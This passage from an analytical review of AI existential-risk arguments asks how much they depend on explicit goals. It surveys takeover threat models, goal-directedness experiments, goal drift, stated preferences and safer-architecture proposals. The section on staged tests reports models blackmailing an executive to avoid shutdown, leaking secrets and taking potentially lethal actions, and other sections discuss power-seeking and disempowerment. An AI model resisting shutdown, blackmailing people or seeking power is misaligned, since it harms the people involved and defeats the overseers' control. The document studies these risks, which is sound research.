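| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

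Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's premises don't specify how a system stores its goals, whether it can change them or where its knowledge comes from. They do require the system to plan, which rules out a machine made entirely of reflexes, but a network could plan without a separate search program.

Architecture matters less directly. Someone who thinks companies will be satisfied with AI that doesn't plan should lower the 80%. Someone who thinks trained networks learn good values easily should lower the 40% in the third row. If that figure were 10%, the total would drop to about 1.3%. These are disagreements about incentives and training, and Loosemore's case against goal stacks doesn't settle them.

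### Grace's gaps

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for flaws in the basic case for AI risk, which has three steps: superhuman AI will probably be goal-directed, its goals will probably be bad, and AI with bad goals will probably take control of the future.

Grace thinks that "goal-directed" may not mean the same thing at each step of the argument. People have a good economic reason to build machines that can take an objective and achieve it, but the machine that grabs every available resource is a utility maximizer, which is much more extreme. Grace uses the term *pseudo-agents* for systems in between, which push towards an outcome without consistently taking every opportunity to bring it about. A robot with a huge number of reflexes ("if the body is in the hallway, move north") might tidy a house very well, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to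 make houses tidy, and it would have no reason to turn itself into something that did.

Employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in surprising ways, and they may feel the same about AI. Grace imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting sales and drawing up strategies. They don't invent nanotechnology to control shoppers' brains, because nobody designed them to do that.

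This matters for the removal test because instrumental convergence may not need a stored utility function, but it does need a system that takes unusual opportunities when they arise. Goal-directed behavior therefore comes in degrees, and an argument that works for a strongly goal-directed system may not work for a weakly goal-directed one. In 2022 Grace guessed that machine learning was producing something closer to the reflex robot. Today's agents find unexpected ways to get a result often enough that that guess seems outdated, though this doesn't make them utility maximizers.

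Grace also criticizes an older supporting argument, that human values are fragile. Yudkowsky had suggested that if programmers left out a single value, such as the dislike of boredom, the best future by the AI's standards might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. People who list values by hand might make that mistake, but a network that learns from millions of faces almost never leaves out a nose. The fragility argument depends more than any other here on the AI's knowledge being built by hand. The newer worry is that a network may learn human values accurately and still pursue something else, and Grace accepts that such a network's goals could be very far from the intended ones.

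Some of the other gaps in the argument for AI risk have nothing to do with goals. Human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, so a machine slightly cleverer than one person might not be able to outdo a whole society. A genius in the Stone Age might have spent all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people working for several years. This is less reassuring when companies run millions of copies of an AI.

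### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of the claim that arguments for AI risk depend on AI having fixed goals. The argument he disputes is that developers train AI on many tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and so the AI learns to seek power in general. He objects that this assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which it pursues by coldly calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers have found the company's models to be far more psychologically complicated. He says models pick up many human-like personalities from the text they learn from, and later training mostly selects among these rather than giving them a new goal.

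Amodei's own worry is milder but harder to refute. He argues that AI models develop many strange behaviors, that some of these will be coherent and persistent, and that some of those will be destructive. A model might be influenced by stories it has read about AI rebellions, or conclude that it is in a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also decide that humans deserve extinction because they eat animals. This last example is a good answer to Müller and Cannon as well, because the AI reaches its destructive conclusion by reflecting on ethics.

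Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. Writers use a machine that wants only paperclips because the arithmetic is simpler. A machine could just as well maximize

2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks

and it would still have a use for all the matter it could get. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, who quotes this reply, calls Amodei's description a straw man and adds that power is useful even to an agent that follows rules or tries to be virtuous.

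Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but this answers only part of the objection. The machine whose goals include staples and clocks still adds everything up and looks for the highest total. Amodei doubts that AI models work like that. A person with many habits and loyalties isn't maximizing their sum, and might turn down a chance to gain power without calculating anything.

One reader of the essay argued that an AI that doesn't seek power in some form won't be capable enough to do what its makers want, and that somebody else could build a stronger AI that does seek power. Another gave the example of a coding agent that might understand that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of finishing a program. The agent wouldn't act on this, the reader argued, because training has shaped it to write code, not to maximize the probability that the code gets written.

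The coding agent is a good counterexample to the claim that competence *requires* seeking power, at least for the work agents do today. It does little to answer the argument about competition, because companies might still build something more ruthless if it performed better. thezvi expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological quirks and act close to optimally. That is possible, but it is a prediction about training and competition and doesn't follow from the meaning of intelligence.

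Both sides think catastrophe is possible without a single fixed goal, but they disagree about how likely it is. In a footnote, Amodei says that the simple model makes other assumptions too, and that dropping them should make people less worried about the particular scenario it describes but more worried about behavior nobody has predicted.

### Harms that need no AI goal

Amodei lists five kinds of risk, and only one concerns goals the AI itself might have. In another, a terrorist uses an obedient AI to cause mass destruction. In a third, a dictator or a company could use obedient AI to seize power. The other two are economic disruption, such as mass unemployment, and the destabilizing effects of very rapid change.

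The misuse argument holds without any of these assumptions, because the harmful goal belongs to a person. An AI that designs a pathogen on request can be dangerous without any motivation of its own. Even a goal-stack machine with hand-built knowledge could be dangerous in this way if it were competent enough. Making an AI more obedient would help with the wish-granter, but it would not stop the dictator.

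People could also lose influence gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI plotting it, simply because managers keep choosing the cheaper option.

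thezvi expects AIs that merely take part in the economy to end up controlling a growing share of resources. Grace doubts that this would follow automatically, because AI systems generally don't receive wages, and the proceeds of their work go to their owners. But this still leaves everyone who isn't an owner with less influence. Whether AIs or a few people end up with the power is an important question, and the way an AI stores its goals has little to do with the answer.

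### Results of the test

The table shows whether each conclusion still holds without each part. "Partly" means the system has to foresee consequences or keep some stable aim, but doesn't need a separate component to do so.

| Argument | Without an explicit goal | Without a fixed goal | Without explicit search | Without hand-built knowledge | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers in the 2001 goal-system design | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Actions chosen for their predicted results |
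| Safeguards in the same design | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Supergoals that programmers can find |
| Literal wish-granter | No | No | Yes | Yes | A wish that the machine can't reinterpret |
| Fragile values | No | Partly | Yes | No | A written list with something missing |
| Self-protection and gathering resources | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Aims that extend into the future |
| Protecting the final goal | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | An agent that minds if its goal changes |
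| Orthogonality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only that such a mind is possible |
| Learned optimizers | No | Partly | No | Yes | A network that learns its own objective |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skills that carry over when the aim doesn't |
| Retargetability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settings that nobody has chosen carefully |
| Carlsmith's premises | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Planning, and incentives to build planners |
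| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A person with a harmful goal |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Institutions that stop needing people |

Several of these entries are judgment calls, but the column for hand-built knowledge is hard to dispute. Only the argument from fragile values depends on hand-built knowledge, because it is about mistakes people make when they write values down. An explicit goal matters to more of the arguments, though in the one about learned optimizers, nobody wrote the goal.

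### Measuring dependence

Dependence can also be a matter of degree. Let G be the statement that goal-stack designs with hand-built knowledge will reach robust generality, and let C be a catastrophe of some particular kind. The law of total probability splits the chance of C into two parts:

P(C) = P(G) × P(C | G) + P(not G) × P(C | not G)

Here P(C | G) is the chance of the catastrophe if G is true, and P(C | not G) is the chance if G is false. Someone who learns that G is false should change their estimate from P(C) to P(C | not G). The size of the change measures how much their worry depended on goal stacks. The strict form of the dependence claim is that P(C | not G) is zero.

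All the figures below are invented. They assume that P(G) is 5%.

| Catastrophe from | Chance if G is true | Chance if G is false | Overall chance | Change on learning that G is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A literal wish-granter | 20% | 1% | 1.95% | Falls by about half |
| A learned goal | 4% | 10% | 9.7% | Rises slightly |
| Misuse | 5% | 5% | 5% | None |

For the wish-granter, the overall chance is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195. The risk from a learned goal, by contrast, is higher if hand-built designs fail, because any general AI people build is then more likely to be a trained network. A person with these estimates should worry a little more about learned goals after reading a convincing proof of the capability claim.

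The reason goal stacks fail also matters. If they fail because machines can't become generally intelligent at all, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, catastrophe from a learned goal should also be much less likely. Loosemore's reasons don't make it less likely, since he thinks another design would succeed.

If P(G) is 5%, someone who strictly accepts the dependence claim can't put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, however dangerous goal-stack machines would be. Anyone with a higher estimate must attribute the rest of the risk to other kinds of AI. To rebut that estimate, a critic has to show that trained networks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the failure of Cyc isn't evidence for that.

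## Evidence on goal-directed behaviour in systems without built-in goals

Today's leading AI models are trained networks, and nobody programs a goal into them. If the arguments for AI risk depend on built-in goals, these models shouldn't pursue outcomes as persistently as those arguments require.

Most experiments on these models test either the effect of an instruction in the prompt, such as "maximize profits", or a tendency left by training. A model that works hard on an assigned task shows that a network can be goal-directed, but not that it would pursue anything without the assignment or keep the same aim over time.

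### Planning inside game-playing networks

Game-playing networks receive no prompt, so any goal they have must come from training. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards alone. Unlike MuZero, the network had no search program and no separate world model. The paper tests whether it planned anyway or just had a large collection of habits.

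The researchers trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when the way was blocked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

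A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the network's activity. They prepared 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. When they added the pattern representing the long route to the network's last layer, the agent took the long walk 98.8% of the time and the long push 80.6% of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

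Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each laid out like a map of the board, and 59 of them hold the plan. In one of these, for example, a high value on a square means "from here, go right". The learned weights extend a route one square at a time. If the route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and cancels it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, compared with a 10.5% drop when the same was done to the other 37.

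Taufeeque and colleagues say this settles whether the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 exist. The agent also shows a harmless mismatch between the training objective and the learned one. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the plan channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent tends to choose short routes only because they reach the target first, and the researchers used this to make it choose a longer one.

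These studies are good evidence for goal-directed behavior without a programmed goal. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied kept planning even when the researchers added boxes or made walls appear and disappear. The evidence for a stable goal is weaker, since the network has had only one task. Its memory is also laid out as a grid, which suits a game played on one, and Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

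The evidence from chess is more mixed. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search program, but the network plays well by itself. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. A probe of the stronger network's internal activity could predict, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. The researchers also disturbed the activity on the square where that later move would land. The average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Disturbing the most important of the unrelated squares would have lowered it only to about 37%.

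Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles where looking ahead was likely, so they didn't show that the network always looks ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies a lot between positions.

The chess network sometimes finds the winning move and then doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output was a different one. The network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same selection rules, so the failure is not rare. Nearly half of the missed puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97% of cases the network's own estimate of who would win favored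 the correct move. But most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the later layers favored safe play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from safety, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles.

This is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but also evidence against the idea that everything in a capable network serves a single goal. Part of the network had computed how to win, but a general tendency toward caution overrode it. That is closer to Pope's picture of values as many separate influences than to a wrapper-mind. Different training might remove the tendency, and the complete chess engine has a search program that can catch some of these errors.

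### How fully models use their abilities

Language models can usually state a plan for a task, but they don't always put much effort into it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

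A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model's measurements are noisy, so it should measure each block several times. Picking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model's measuring skill, tested separately, would allow 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

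In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using three to five blocks. None was clearly fully goal-directed on this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

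The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to measure something real about them. This is evidence of partly goal-directed behavior towards a goal in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model has a stable goal of its own. The main weakness is that a low score may mean either that a model lacks drive or that it has a competing tendency from training, such as keeping its answers short. The models are also old by now. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the results of their own actions, whereas agents in 2026 complete very long tasks.

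Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as it navigated fully visible mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. Probes of its internal activity recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly agreed with this map.

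When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, although it was now useless, and 75% of the agent's wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, one with a key on it, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time.

So a language model can pursue a subgoal for a good reason and still go after the same object when that reason is gone. Pursuing the subgoal is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but going after the object without a reason looks more like a habit. However, the prompt explained the symbol for a key, which may have been enough to make the model treat the key as important. Results from one small model in a simple maze also provide little evidence about the largest models.

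### Drift from an assigned goal

Long tasks can test whether a model keeps pursuing an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt set a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed for the opposite goal, such as profit, but never ordered the model to switch. If a model normally put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its assigned goal but only 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

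Every model drifted when given a plain statement of its goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly removed the drift.

In a harder version, the model had to pursue profit for a while to help it cut emissions later, then switch back at the right time. This mimics the worry that an advanced AI could come to treat a means as an end in itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the emissions goal after 16. Models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones.

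Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were mostly copying their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced a model's earlier replies with random text, the model drifted more afterwards the more random text there was. The same amount of filler in a single message had much less effect. But few of the correlations were statistically significant, so this explanation is tentative.

Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 rounds in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-235B with an explicit prompt. They then had these models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued to drift. Some of the others recognized the right goal but failed to bring the fund back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted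 drift consistently across the experiments.

In another of their experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. A lasting desire for profit is an unlikely explanation, because the version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly did switch. Still, an observer who saw only the later rounds could easily mistake this inertia for a commitment to making money.

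The drift experiments are evidence that models behave in goal-directed ways but don't hold a fixed goal, at least when the goal comes from a prompt. An instruction is only one influence on the model, and a long record of contrary behaviour can outweigh it. This is not entirely reassuring, because the newest models tested drifted the least, and Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that never drifts could be harder to correct and better at carrying out a deceptive plan.

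The main weakness of both studies is that their setup is unrealistic, since real funds rarely have to choose between two opposite goals while people constantly argue for the wrong one. Some of the measured drift probably also came from models misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5-mini, for example, followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt made clear that it should sell shares it already held. Neither study tested goals that come from training.

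### Consistent preferences

Researchers have looked for goals that come from training by asking models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to choose one, and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ²(x), and the chance of choosing x over y is

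P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This kind of formula fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model tossed a coin for each choice, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, like the apple, cherry and banana in the money pump, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. Some of the preferences were ugly. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist changes to their values.

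Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems, which may be guiding what they do. Their main evidence that these values guide behaviour comes from open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, but these are still questions about preferences, in a slightly different form.

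The consistency seems real. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to choose between films, and between 3.8% and 12.7% of the triples of films formed cycles. This is far below chance, though higher than in Mazeika and colleagues' study, perhaps because two good films are harder to tell apart than a parrot and a change in the law. The four large models also ranked the films in much the same order when the researchers reworded the question.

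Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences motivate anything. They first repeated the earlier result with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Then they gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the task and low in the other. Other AI models, which weren't told about the sponsor, judged which essay was better.

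| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong plea to do well, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, even though the pleas show that the models could have written better. A model's stated preferences didn't make it try harder.

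This is a serious problem for the claim that consistent answers reveal goals, but training may have given models the professional habit of working equally well for causes they like less, as a good human translator would. The models did write worse when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences of their work made some difference. Zhou and Ackerman chose those harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. They also cite earlier research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations.

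*Utility Engineering* provides evidence that language models have stable preferences when they answer questions. Having such preferences isn't the same as having a stable goal, so the paper by itself is only weak evidence of goal-directed behaviour.

### Wrong goals and random errors

When a capable model fails, it may be pursuing the wrong thing, or it may simply be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts:

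error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. *Variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose three agents each have to order 100 spare parts on four occasions. The error is the average squared difference between the number ordered and 100.

| Orders | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
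|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109, 110, 111, 110 | 110 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 0.5% |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100, 120, 100, 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The agent in the top row behaves as if its target were 110. The agent in the middle row is just as wrong overall, but shows no sign of aiming at anything other than 100.

Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of this formula for multiple-choice answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Hard questions taking longer can't be the only reason, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, although about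 equally accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it. The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

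The results count against a stable wrong goal in these tests. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so a model can be more incoherent even if its behaviour varies less. If a small model has a bias² of 100 and a variance of 50, and a large one has 4 and 16, incoherence rises from 33% to 80%, even though the large model is more accurate and its variance is about two-thirds lower.

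The choice of tasks matters even more. A wrong answer to a physics question usually comes from not knowing the physics, so there is no reason to expect a hidden goal behind it. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks rewarded the right thing, and they say bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. Many people who worry about learned goals have that second case in mind.

Random errors also matter less if developers can cancel them out. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average real-world actions, such as sending an email. But it can often check its work before it acts, and if such checks catch random errors better than consistent ones, the remaining errors will look more like the result of a wrong goal.

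### Blackmail in staged tests

The best-known experiments on harmful agents are Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" tests from 2025, which gave language models control of tools in fictional companies and then put obstacles in the way of their goals. In one test, a model that handled a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and found evidence that he was having an affair. According to the version of Anthropic's account in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer in the tests acted harmfully in at least some cases. They blackmailed people, leaked company secrets and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

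Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had written a story in which blackmail was an obvious way out and had given the model the material for it. Language models are trained on a lot of fiction, so the model may have been continuing the story the way such stories usually go. It may also have been responding to signs that the scenario was a test.

This is a good reason not to use the frequency of blackmail in these tests to predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the behavior, because a model that blackmails someone while acting out a story still does harm if the email account is real. The tests are therefore evidence of goal-directed behavior, and they show that it can include resisting shutdown, as instrumental convergence would suggest. They are poor evidence of a stable goal, because the story provided both the aim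 and the threat. Stronger evidence would be the same model protecting the same aim across many unrelated situations.

The objection is also weaker now that agents have misbehaved outside staged tests. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. These cases don't show that the agents had stable goals, because an agent that pursues an assigned task too aggressively can do the same damage as one with a goal of its own.

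## Whether a different architecture would lower the risk

In tests, models that nobody had programmed with a goal blackmailed executives, so leaving explicit goals out of a design isn't enough to make it safe. Some researchers want to build in explicit goals that people can read, while others want a machine with no goals at all.

### Goals in plain sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for readable goals. Their *language agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in a file as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are all language agents. Each resident starts with a short life story. The program adds the resident's observations to the file, picks out the important ones, and has the model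 write a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running for local office and spent the day asking people to vote for him.

Nobody has to turn a language agent's goal into a formula. Researchers once rewarded a robot for the height of the bottom of a red Lego brick, hoping it would stack the brick on a blue one, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent told to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" would know that flipping the brick doesn't achieve this. It should also be able to tell means from ends. An earlier agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys after it had plenty, whereas a language agent would understand that the extra keys are useless. And if a language agent did plan to seize power, people or a weaker AI could read the plan and stop it.

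Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use Carlsmith's estimates to show how much this might matter once AGI exists:

| Premise | Carlsmith | If language agents help a lot | If they help modestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
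| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The three reductions are illustrative, and they all depend on the sentences in the file accurately describing what the agent is pursuing. If the sentences are wrong, all three reductions fail together and the risk stays at 10%. If there is a 20% chance of that, and the risk otherwise falls to 0.05%, the overall risk is about 2%, which is forty times the 0.05% figure.

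Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals and slips them into a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They answer that the model wouldn't know its output was driving an agent, and that it could carry out a long scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where anyone could read them. The first answer is out of date, because prompts now routinely specify which tools a model controls. The second is better, but a tendency in the network's weights is present every time the program calls the model, so it doesn't need notes. The small model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes had a plainly stated goal but sometimes picked up a useless key, which is the kind of mistake that language agents were supposed to avoid.

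The paper concedes that developers would have reason to invest in reinforcement learning if it produced better agents. They have since used it to train the language models, so the readable file and the reward-trained network are now parts of the same system. The file is still useful for catching bad plans, but it doesn't justify a two-hundredfold cut in the risk.

Another critic, Yum, objected that an AI that is easier to align is also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper's central claim concerns only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. That is a fair reply, but the risk of misuse would still be the same or greater.

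### Services with limited authority

In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that very advanced AI could be many services, each with a bounded task, rather than one agent. Together, the services might do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services.

A government planning a railway could have some models draw up routes and others look for problems. Officials would choose a plan or ask for changes. Other models would then carry out parts of the plan with fixed budgets and permissions, while others monitored the results. This arrangement would limit what each model may do, but not how intelligent it is.

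In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) expects this to work because AI systems are selected differently from animals. Evolution selected whole organisms for surviving and reproducing, so a drive for self-preservation shapes everything animals do. AI developers select network weights, designs and training methods for doing useful tasks, and no system has to keep itself in existence to pass its traits on. Drexler thinks the result is closer to a domestic animal than a wild one. He also points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, so the argument doesn't cover a system that merely reasons about goals when asked.

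This is a good reason not to assume that every intelligent machine wants to survive. But Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from playing chess. Drexler also accepts that goal-directed behavior can arise from reinforcement learning, imitation of people in the training data, designs that maintain persistent goals, or economic pressure. He calls this *contingent agency*, because developers could avoid it by making different choices.

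Soares had earlier argued, in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that an AI system can't easily complete long tasks without "wanting" things. By "wanting" he means only that the system keeps returning to its target when something gets in the way, which he argues long tasks require. One critic answered that a language model can suggest a way around each obstacle when asked, without itself wanting anything.

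The critic is right about the model, but Soares's point may still apply to the whole assembly of services. Suppose the railway's monitoring service reports that a landowner has refused to sell, and the planning service automatically works out how to pressure the landowner. The assembly keeps working towards building the railway even though neither service has that goal. If officials have to approve each new plan, they can stop it. So the safety of Drexler's proposal comes mostly from people making the choices, and much less from dividing up the work.

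Drexler worries more about systems that harm people by succeeding at pleasing them, as social media algorithms did when they increased engagement and spread addiction and polarization. Bounded services could cause this kind of harm even if none of them exceeded its authority.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the ability to act on the world. Bengio and his colleagues think an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by giving probabilities.

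It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and they put the chance that a new chemical is deadly at 0%, 1% and 80%. The average is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 8.3%

A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would report no danger.

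The Scientist AI would also treat text as evidence about its writers. If a web page claims that a drug is safe, the system learns that somebody wrote this and separately estimates whether the drug is safe. It could therefore study human lies and ambitions without imitating them, whereas an ordinary chatbot is first trained to imitate what people write.

The 2025 proposal also relies on simplicity to exclude theories with hidden agendas. As in AIXI, each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight, so an agenda that takes 10 bits to describe makes a theory about a thousand times less likely. This helps only if the system calculates the weights properly. In practice a neural network has to approximate the calculation, and the penalty on theories doesn't stop the network from acquiring aims of its own.

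### The 2026 safety argument

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the problem of the network itself in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Honesty alone doesn't make a predictor safe, because some forecasts make themselves true. In their toy example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces any probability of "right" between 25% and 75%, that becomes the real probability. A predictor could steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, without ever giving a wrong probability.

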